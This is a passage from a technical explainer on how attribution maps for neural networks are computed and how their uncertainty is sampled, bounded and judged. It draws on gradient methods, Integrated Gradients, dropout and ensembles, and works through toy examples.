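# Uncertainty in gradient-based explanations of neural networks: how distributions of explanations are produced and judged

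## Gradient-based explanations and why one map is not enough

A neural network that classifies images takes in an array of pixel values and returns one score for each class. It computes the scores through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the right class usually gets the highest score. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights which pixels raised the score for "dog" on a particular photograph. An attribution map is an attempt to show this by giving every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to one output of the network. When the input is an image, people usually draw the numbers as colours and call the result a heatmap or saliency map.

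Gradient-based methods compute these numbers from the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Deep-learning software can already calculate these derivatives because training uses similar ones. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and suggested that specialists could consult them on borderline cases.

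A specialist who did so would have a single map from a single trained network. This pointwise explanation has no error bar. If training had started from different random weights, the network might have graded just as well, but the map might have highlighted different pixels. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) produce many maps for the same input and measure how much they vary, a quantity they call explanation uncertainty.

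### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for class $c$ were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

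$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

To get the map, one runs the image forward through the network, takes the score of the chosen class, and propagates its derivative back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the sign and keep the largest value across the three colour channels of each pixel. The whole thing costs one backward pass. (Even these early maps were averages, as it happens: the published pictures combine ten maps from cropped and mirrored copies of each image, with no indication of how far the ten differed.)

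A derivative measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Sensitivity isn't quite the same as contribution. In a linear model without a constant term, multiplying each weight by its feature value gives the exact contributions. Doing the same in a deep network, with the gradient in place of the weights, is called Gradient × Input.

Both versions fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the output.

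### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation keeps the single backward pass and changes what happens at each ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it to see which part of an image activates a given unit deep inside a network, and others took it over for explaining class scores. The procedure for a class score is:

1. Run the image forward and record the input $f_i^l$ to every ReLU unit $i$ in layer $l$.
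2. Start the backward pass with a 1 at the chosen class score and 0 at all the others.
3. Go back layer by layer, using ordinary derivatives everywhere except at the ReLUs.
4. At each ReLU, let the signal $R_i^{l+1}$ from above through only if the unit was active and the signal is itself positive:

$$R_i^l = \mathbf{1}(f_i^l > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_i^{l+1} > 0)\cdot R_i^{l+1}$$

The map is the array that reaches the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation applies only the first of the two conditions, while the deconvolutional network (deconvnet), an older visualisation method, applies only the second. The table shows what each rule passes down when a signal of 3 or −3 reaches a ReLU whose forward input was 2 or −2.

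| Forward input | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient in the second row. A negative signal belongs to a unit that lowers the score, and Springenberg and colleagues block it because doing so makes the pictures much sharper. They acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient but "an imputed version".

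The drawback is easy to see in a small network that Sundararajan and colleagues use, $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At the input (3, 1) the output is 1, and raising $x_2$ lowers it one for one, so the gradient is (1, −1). Guided Backpropagation returns (1, 0) because it blocks the negative signal that reaches the ReLU on $x_2$. Researchers also dispute whether its sharp pictures reflect what a large network has learned.

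### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the flat-function problem by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image. It follows the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

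$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the levelled-off function above, with reference input 0 and actual input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which equals the rise in output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This property also provides a check on the finite sum. Taking the gradient at the kink as zero, the example gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.99 with 200, so 20 steps are too few here. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300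 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise adding steps until the total matches the change in output.

On the network that caused problems for Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives the two features scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The second feature's score stays negative, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

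The choice of reference input affects the map. Sundararajan and colleagues want one whose score is close to zero, but they warn that a low score isn't enough. Someone could alter an ordinary photograph until its score for "elephant" vanished, and traces of the alteration would then appear in the map. Neither a black image nor an image of pure noise contains objects, and the black image tends to give cleaner edges.

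The main argument for Integrated Gradients is that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only its straight-line path satisfies a particular set of axioms. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same map, even if their internals differ. The map for a weighted sum of two networks must be the weighted sum of their maps (linearity). Maps must also satisfy completeness, give zero to features the function ignores, and give equal scores to features that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, counts the several known derivations from axioms as support for Integrated Gradients but adds that each one restricts in advance which kinds of method are considered.

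A map can depend on the method even when the function is known exactly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference input (0, 0) and actual input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, switches features on one at a time, averages over all possible orders, and gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

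### Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and LIME

Three other methods regularly appear alongside these. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps. It then sums the maps, weighted by those averages, and keeps the positive part. The heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks they used) but specific to the class, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

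*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to that unit, so the total stays the same down to the pixels.

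Papers often compare gradient methods with LIME, which treats the network as a black box and doesn't use its gradients. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) grey out random patches of the image, record how the output changes, and fit a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them around ten minutes, and Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro left LIME out of their image experiments because it needs so much computation.

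### Two networks that agree on everything they were tested on

Suppose a dataset has two features that are always equal, so that every training input has the form $(t, t)$. One network learns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and another learns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. They give the same output on every training input and every test input from the same source, so their accuracy is identical. At the input $(1, 1)$ both return 1, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the first network and $(0, 1)$ for the second.

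A better explanation method doesn't help. Guided Backpropagation gives the same two maps, since every signal is positive. So does Integrated Gradients from (0, 0), and the scores in each map add up to 1, as they should. The two networks also compute different functions. At (1, 0), an input that never occurs in the data, the first returns 1 and the second returns 0, so the axiom about networks that compute the same function for every input doesn't apply. Each map correctly describes its own network, and the maps differ because the networks rely on different features.

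What decides between them can be as slight as the starting weights. Consider a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$ that has to learn the output $t$ for positive $t$. Because the two features are always equal, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays where it began. The data fix only the sum, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.1) therefore ends at (1, 0), and a run that starts at (−0.1, 0.9) ends at (0, 1). Other starting points lead to other pairs that add up to 1, all with a perfect fit and each with its own map. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink the difference over time.)

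Somebody who trained only the first network would report that $x_1$ matters and $x_2$ doesn't. Somebody with both networks could report the mean map, (0.5, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each feature (dividing by the number of maps; dividing by one fewer gives about 0.71). A spread as large as the mean is a warning that the single map depended on which network training happened to produce. The mean alone would also mislead, because although it is the exact gradient of a model that averages the two outputs, neither trained network relies equally on the two features.

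Real features are seldom exactly equal, but neighbouring pixels often have similar values, and so do many columns in a table of measurements. This leaves training much of the same freedom.

### Uncertainty in an explanation and explanations of uncertainty

A separate line of research with a similar-sounding aim tries to identify which input features make a model unsure about a prediction. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro call this problem and that of uncertainty in the explanations themselves "unrelated". Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, compute an uncertainty score from several networks' class probabilities and pass it back to the pixels, so that the map for a badly written digit should mark the strokes that make it ambiguous. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric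 Uncertainty*, give a network a second output for the expected variance of its error and apply standard explanation methods to that output. Both methods still produce a single map, which explains the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction and would benefit from an error bar as much as any other map.

That is a little too strong. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, an evaluation of maps that explain uncertainty, say that one can equate the two under specific constraints:

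- The explanation method must be linear in the prediction, so that adding or scaling outputs adds or scales their maps.
- It must obey conservation: the scores in each map add up to the prediction.
- The uncertainty must come from an ensemble, meaning several networks or several randomised versions of one, and the measure of uncertainty must be the variance of their predictions.

By their account, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients qualify, but LIME and the versions of SHAP that estimate Shapley values by sampling do not.

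The reasoning goes back to Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. If the map $e$ of each network adds up to its prediction $y$, then the variance of the predictions is the variance of a sum, and it breaks up into the covariances between features across the ensemble:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

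The terms with $i = j$ are the variances of the individual scores, which are the squares of the standard deviations in a spread map. Schiller and colleagues use only these diagonal terms as their explanation of the uncertainty.

In the toy case this goes wrong even though all three constraints hold. Each feature has a variance of 0.25 across the two maps, and the covariance between the features is −0.25, since one score goes up exactly when the other goes down. The four entries of the matrix sum to zero, which is correct because both networks predict 1 and there is no predictive uncertainty to explain. The diagonal alone still attributes 0.25 of uncertainty to each feature. Bley and colleagues point out that a diagonal summary can never show a feature reducing uncertainty, and they propose summing each column of the matrix instead. Here that correctly gives zero for both features. The equivalence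 therefore holds for the full covariance matrix, while a spread map alone describes only how the explanations vary.

Networks can also differ in their predictions while their explanations are identical. Suppose one network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 1$. Their predictions at (1, 1) are 1 and 2, a variance of 0.25, but they have the same gradients and the same Integrated Gradients from (0, 0). Integrated Gradients distributes only the difference between the prediction and the score at the reference input. That score is 0 for the first network and 1 for the second, so conservation fails for the second. The advice to pick a reference input with a score near zero therefore has to hold for every member of an ensemble.

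The problem with LIME is randomness in the explanation method itself. Schiller and colleagues recomputed their uncertainty maps with new random seeds on a dataset of wines with 11 measurements each, and compared how the maps ranked the measurements. When they used dropout (randomly switching off units) to create the ensemble, the rank correlation between runs was 0.967 for Integrated Gradients, 0.128 for LIME and 0.005 for sampled SHAP. Cosine similarity, another measure of agreement, stayed near 0.95 for both LIME and SHAP, but this is weak evidence that their maps are stable. Both methods spread the scores almost evenly over the 11 measurements, and two nearly even maps have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the measurements differently.

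## What an explanation distribution is and how it is sampled

The single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$, whose training data fix only the sum $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, illustrates a distribution of maps. At the input (1, 1) its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so each choice of weights gives a map. If every value of $w_1$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible after training, the map is uniformly distributed on the line segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature then scores above 0.8 with probability 0.2, because its score is $w_1$.

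Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the explanation distribution in the same way for networks of any size. Keep the input $x$ fixed and write $\tau_x(\theta)$ for the map that an attribution method produces when the network has weights $\theta$. If the weights follow a distribution $q$, then the explanation distribution $Q_x$ gives a set $A$ of maps the probability

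$$Q_x(A) = q\big(\{\theta : \tau_x(\theta) \in A\}\big)$$

The probability that the map has some property is the total probability, under $q$, of all the weights that lead to a map with that property. Mathematicians call $Q_x$ the push-forward of $q$ through $\tau_x$. The method only has to be measurable, which ensures that these probabilities exist. $Q_x$ need not have a density. For example, the toy maps all lie on a line, which has no area, so no density over the plane could describe them. This causes no trouble in practice, because people work with samples from $Q_x$ and never need a formula for it.

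The natural choice for $q$ is the posterior, the distribution over weights that remains plausible after training. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to the product

$$p(\theta) \cdot p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the plausibility of the weights before training and $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ measures how well they fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$. To turn the product into a proper distribution, one has to divide it by its integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Researchers therefore use an approximation, such as random dropout, a set of separately trained networks or a Gaussian around the trained weights. So there are two distributions of maps. The ideal one, $P_x$, would come from the exact posterior, and $Q_x$ comes from the approximation. All the maps that anyone draws come from $Q_x$.

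### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers were sampling explanation maps before anyone had a general definition of an explanation distribution. In *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2020, online November 2019), Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen studied networks that outline polyps in images of the colon. They combined Guided Backpropagation with Monte Carlo dropout, which turns off a different random set of units on each pass, to estimate how uncertain the important input features were.

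Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, made this general the following June. They treat the map $R$ as a random variable:

$$p(R \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int \left\{ \int p(R \mid x, g)\, p(g \mid x, W)\, dg \right\} p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights and $g$ for whatever the method needs from the network, such as its gradient. If only the weights are random, the inner integral puts all its probability on a single map for each $W$, so each sample is produced by drawing weights and computing their map. Bykov and colleagues did this 100 times per photograph, using dropout and layer-wise relevance propagation on a standard image network. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work quantifying the uncertainty of neural network explanations, though the polyp study had already done so for one method.

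Others developed similar methods within months. *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty* (2020) also combined relevance propagation with dropout. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) trained several networks independently and took the standard deviation of their scores at each time step.

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on an ensemble of 100 networks and a Gaussian approximation as well as dropout. Their formula for the distribution, $\int R_W(x)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW$, contains a slip, because the integral as written is the mean map. The sampling rule they state next to it is correct, and the push-forward notation avoids the problem.

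Chen and colleagues add a distinction between $P_x$ and $Q_x$, along with some guarantees about samples. They also cover ensembles, which have no formula for $q$. In an ensemble, the random choices in training (starting weights, order of the data) determine the trained weights, and those determine the map, so the randomness passes through two functions instead of one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, still lists a principled framework for uncertainty in attributions as an open problem, and asks what the distribution of one feature's score should mean. The push-forward explains where that distribution comes from, but not what a user should conclude from it.

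### Drawing the maps

The procedure for one input is:

1. Fix the input, the attribution method with all its settings (for Integrated Gradients, the reference input and the number of steps) and the output to explain.
2. Draw one set of weights $\theta^{(s)}$ from $q$.
3. Run the input forward through the network with these weights and record the prediction.
4. Take the score of the class fixed in step 1, whatever class this particular network ranks first.
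5. Compute the map, using the same weights for every evaluation that the method needs.
6. Store the map with its signs and original scale.
7. Go back to step 2 until there are $S$ maps.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong with dropout. Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at many points along a path, and software that drops a new random set of units on every pass will use a different network at every point. Each map is then an average over many networks, and the maps will look more alike than they should. In the toy case, $w_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.29. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the first feature a score of $w_1$, so the scores have the same spread. With fresh weights at each of 50 steps, the spread drops to $0.29/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.04, although the weights are just as uncertain.

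*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) explains classifiers that recognise faults in the voltage of a power grid. It uses occlusion, which blanks out one stretch of the waveform at a time and records how far the probability of the class falls. Within each draw, the same sampled network, including the same dropout units, evaluates the original waveform and its 73 blanked-out versions, so one explanation with 100 draws takes 7,400 evaluations. Gradient methods also repeat their work for every draw. For 100 draws, a plain gradient needs 100 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 5,000.

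### Which output to explain

Step 4 rules out letting each sampled network explain its own predicted class. For example, suppose two networks each give class A the score $a x_1$ and class B the score $b x_2$, with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$ in the first network and $a = 1$ and $b = 1.1$ in the second. The networks are nearly identical, but for the input (1, 1) the first predicts A and the second predicts B.

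| | First network | Second network | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of own predicted class | (1.1, 0) | (0, 1.1) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| Gradient of class A | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.05, 0) | (0.05, 0) |

In both networks, $x_1$ is evidence for A and $x_2$ is evidence for B, and the networks differ only in which class scores slightly higher. They appear to disagree completely about the features in the first row because one map explains class A and the other explains class B, so the average of the two maps explains neither class.

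In their main experiments, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro take the gradient of the network's prediction, and they note that the predicted class can differ from one sampled network to the next. Some of the spread in the resulting maps may therefore be disagreement about the class. They also tried computing the gradient for the true class, which does not change between samples.

Chen and colleagues include a fixed class in their definition and use the true class in their experiments. This works for testing, when the labels are available. For a network in use, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi take the class that the original, unsampled network predicts and hold it fixed across all draws. Explaining the true class shows what the networks use as evidence for the right answer, even if they predict another class. To explain the decision that the user received, the predicted class is needed instead.

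Fixing the class also has a drawback, because some of the maps may explain a class that the sampled network did not predict. Recording each network's prediction in step 3 shows the user how often this happens. If 40 of 100 networks predict another class, for example, the user can compare their maps with those of the other 60.

One must also specify whether the output is the raw class score or the probability computed from all the scores. The probability of A falls when the score of B rises. For the first network above, the gradient of that probability is about (0.27, −0.25), so $x_2$ counts against A, although it had no effect on A's raw score. For language models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists further possible targets, which are the score of a single token (a word or part of one), the probability of a whole sequence and the correctness of the answer. If each sampled model wrote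 its own answer, the maps would explain different texts, so one would have to choose the text first and have every sampled model score it.

### How far a sample can be from the ideal

The average of $S$ sampled maps can be wrong because $q$ is not the exact posterior, or because $S$ is too small. Chen and colleagues bound the two errors separately. Take a summary $\gamma$ that turns each map into one number and never changes by more than the map itself does, such as the score of a single pixel. Write $\hat{\gamma}$ for its average over $S$ independent draws from $Q_x$, and $\gamma^*$ for its average under the ideal distribution $P_x$. Apart from unlucky samples, which have a total probability of at most $\delta$, the gap between the two averages obeys

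$$|\hat{\gamma} - \gamma^*| \le W_1(P_x, Q_x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = D_R \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

Here $D_R$ is the largest possible distance between two maps, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The second term, $\varepsilon$, is the sampling error. If the summary has a known range, that range can replace $D_R$. For a range of 1 and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), 20 draws give an error of $\sqrt{3.69/40} \approx 0.30$, and 1,000 draws give 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds for all $N$ features of the mean map at once, with $2N$ in place of 2 inside the logarithm. The table shows the effect of this change for scores between 0 and 1.

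| Draws | One feature | All 640 points of a waveform | All 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Extending the guarantee from one pixel to fifty thousand only doubles its width. But with five draws, a common ensemble size, the guarantee for a whole map is wider than the entire range of scores, so it is uninformative.

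These are worst-case figures based only on the range. In the toy example, the mean of 20 draws has a standard error of 0.065, so it will usually be within 0.13 of the right value, less than half of what the bound allows. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested the effect of $S$ on 150 waveforms, measuring the share of the map's total score that fell inside the known fault. For the mean map, this share was 0.615 with 5 draws and 0.614 with 100. For a map of each point's 5th percentile, the share rose from 0.642 to 0.658. The percentile is harder to estimate because with 5 or even 20 draws their rule picks the lowest score. These averages over 150 waveforms can stay steady even if individual maps change a good deal. The bound does not cover percentiles or standard deviations, which Chen and colleagues say need a separate analysis.

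More draws do not reduce the first term, the Wasserstein distance between the exact posterior and its approximation. Suppose the exact posterior is the toy one, with $w_1$ anywhere between 0 and 1, and the approximation puts all its probability on the single network (1, 0). Every draw then gives the first feature a score of 1, so the sample mean is 1 with no spread, while the ideal mean is 0.5. A thousand draws reduce the sampling term to 0.04, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 0.71, the average distance from (1, 0) to a point on the line.

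For a real network nobody knows $W_1(P_x, Q_x)$, since estimating it would take a trustworthy sample from the ideal distribution. Chen and colleagues can only break it down further. They pair weights from the exact posterior with weights from the approximation, and call the pairing $\pi$. For some set $G$ of pairs, they assume that the two maps differ by at most $L_G$ times the distance between the weights. For all the other pairs they allow the largest difference possible:

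$$W_1(P_x, Q_x) \le L_G \int_G \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert\, d\pi + D_R\, \pi(G^c)$$

The last term is needed because a small change in weights can make a gradient map jump. In the toy unit, the weights (1, −0.999) give a total of 0.001 at the input (1, 1), so the unit is active and its gradient is (1, −0.999). The weights (1, −1.001) give −0.001, so the unit is off and its gradient is (0, 0), although the network's output barely changes. An approximation can therefore be close to the posterior in its weights, and even in its predictions, but still produce noticeably different maps.

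### Why raw gradients need an extra assumption

The bound is useful only if $D_R$ is finite. Occlusion guarantees this, because each score is a difference between two probabilities and must lie between −1 and 1. Gradients have no such limit. The gradient of $wx$ is $w$, which can be arbitrarily large if it follows a Gaussian distribution, and the sampling term is then infinite. Integrated Gradients scores can also be arbitrarily large. When the output is a probability, completeness limits their sum, but one feature may still score 100 if another scores −99.5.

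Using the bound with gradients therefore requires assuming that the maps stay within some finite range under both the exact posterior and the approximation. A dropout approximation always meets this condition, because a network has finitely many combinations of units to switch off and so finitely many maps for a given input, although their range may be large and unknown. Without the assumption, the sample mean still approaches the mean of $Q_x$ as the number of draws grows, provided that mean exists, but the bound gives no guarantee for a finite number of draws such as 20 or 100.

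Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 also makes the range finite, but it changes what one is measuring. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi take absolute values and rescale every sampled map before they summarise the sample. In the toy example, this turns (0.6, 0.4) into (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) into (0, 1). The standard deviation of each score rises from 0.29 to 0.5, so mild disagreement looks like complete disagreement. Keeping the original maps, as in step 6, lets one compare the two versions.

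### Variation from the model and from the method

So far a given set of weights has always led to the same map. This holds for plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference input. It fails for LIME, which greys out random patches, and for any gradient method that adds random noise to the input. For these, Chen and colleagues write the map as $R = \tau_x(\theta, \xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for the method's own random choices, made independently of the weights. The variance of the score of feature $n$ then has two parts:

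$$\mathrm{Var}(R_n) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_n \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_n \mid \theta)\big]$$

The first part is variation from the model, which is how much the maps would differ between networks if each network's map were averaged over unlimited runs of the method. The second part is variation from the method, which is how much the map changes between runs on the same network, averaged over networks. If the toy method added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each score, the model would contribute a variance of 0.083 and the method 0.04, for a total of 0.123.

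The usual procedure doesn't separate the two parts of the variance. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once on each sampled network and note that this gives only the total. Separating the parts requires several runs per network, say 5 runs on each of 20 networks. The variance among the 5 runs, averaged over the networks, estimates the method's part. The variance among the 20 network averages estimates the model's part plus a fifth of the method's part, so one has to subtract that fifth. In the toy case, the averages would have a variance of 0.091, and subtracting 0.008 leaves the correct 0.083.

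It matters which part is larger because the remedies differ. LIME becomes steadier when it tries more random patches, so more computing time can reduce the second part. It doesn't reduce the first part, because the networks really do use different features. In the test by Schiller and colleagues, where LIME's ranking of wine measurements changed almost completely with the random seed, much of the apparent uncertainty would have belonged to the second part.

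### Bands for the next draw

A band is a range of scores for each feature that should contain the score from one more sampled network. Draw 20 maps and, for one pixel, note the lowest and the highest score. A 21st draw falls between them with probability 19/21, or about 90%. The reason is symmetry. Among 21 independent draws from the same distribution, the last is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, and it lies outside the band only if it ranks first or last, which has probability 2/21. In general, the range from the $k$-th lowest to the $\ell$-th lowest of $S$ draws contains a new one with probability

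$$\frac{\ell - k}{S + 1}$$

The draws only need to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information; they don't have to be independent. If ties are possible, the probability is at least this large. The result holds whatever the distribution's shape or range, so it applies to raw gradients without extra assumptions. A probability of 95% requires 39 draws, since 38/40 = 0.95.

The 19/21 probability applies to each feature separately. On average, a new map of 224 by 224 pixels will fall outside the band at 2/21 of its pixels, or nearly 4,800. The probability is also an average over all possible sets of 20 draws, and a particular set may give a narrower or wider band.

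Chen and colleagues tested such bands on their voltage classifiers. For dropout and for the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around the trained weights), they drew 40 maps per waveform, built bands from 20 of them and counted how often the other 20 fell inside. To see what to expect, they repeated the count for 100 random half-and-half splits of the maps. For an ensemble of five networks, they took the range of four networks' maps and checked whether the fifth network's map fell inside it, leaving out each network in turn.

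| Source of the maps | Nominal band | Observed coverage | Expected coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | 50% | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Dropout | 80% | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Dropout | 90% | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| Laplace approximation | 50% | 0.446 | 0.470 |
| Laplace approximation | 80% | 0.725 | 0.741 |
| Laplace approximation | 90% | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble, range of four | 60% | 0.601 | 0.600 |

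A band labelled 90% contained only about 82% of new draws, even in the cases that went exactly as expected, because its limits are percentiles computed from 20 values. With the usual interpolation, the 5th percentile of 20 values lies just below the second lowest and the 95th just above the second highest, so the formula gives $17.1/21 \approx 0.81$. Readers should therefore expect a "90% band" on any map made from 20 draws to contain less than 90% of new draws.

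The ensemble's coverage follows from arithmetic and gives no information about the ensemble. If each of five different numbers is left out in turn, the lowest and highest lie outside the range of the other four and the remaining three lie inside, so the coverage is always 3/5. The extra 0.001 can only come from ties or rounding.

The dropout and Laplace tests could have failed only if the 20 draws used to build the bands differed systematically from the 20 used to test them. Chen and colleagues don't explain the small shortfall for Laplace. It could be chance, particularly if all the waveforms shared the same 40 sets of weights, because one unlucky split would then affect every waveform in the same direction.

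A badly wrong sampler would also pass. Suppose an approximation to the toy posterior draws $w_1$ from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01. The range of 20 draws will be roughly 0.98 to 1.02, and it will contain new draws from the same Gaussian 19 times out of 21. But it will contain a draw from the exact posterior, where $w_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1, only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues say they did not compare their bands with a true posterior distribution of explanations. Even that comparison would show only whether the bands describe the plausible networks correctly. Measuring error in the explanations requires reference attributions for the same output and on the same scale, as Chen, Yu and Muttaqi point out. The known location of a voltage fault can't serve as a reference for occlusion scores, which measure how much a network's probability drops when a stretch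 of the waveform is missing.

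## Drawing different networks: dropout, variational weights, ensembles and the Laplace approximation

Different ways of obtaining a distribution $q$ over weights can produce very different amounts of variation in the maps, even for the same input and attribution method. A small example with a known answer is the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$ used earlier, trained on inputs $(t, t)$ with targets $t$. Suppose the squares of the $t$ values sum to 1,000, the targets have noise with variance 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact posterior is then very nearly Gaussian. Under it, $w_1 + w_2$ has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, while $w_1 - w_2$ remains as uncertain as it was before training. Each weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The gradient at (1, 1) is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an accurate sampler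 would produce a standard deviation of 0.71 for both features.

### Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect

Dropout began as a training aid that stops a network from depending too heavily on any one unit. At every training step, it switches off each unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$. Software normally turns dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Training produces one network, and each draw randomly selects a set of its units to switch off for the whole explanation. A network that already has dropout layers needs no further training or storage, but every draw needs its own passes through the network.

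Someone has to choose $p$. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, used 0.5, while Chen and colleagues used 0.2 for their voltage classifiers. The effect is easy to calculate for the toy unit if dropout acts on its two inputs. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $v = p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for a rate of 0.5 and 0.25 for a rate of 0.2. The expected squared error on one example, leaving out the noise in the target, is

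$$t^2\left[(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + v\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\right]$$

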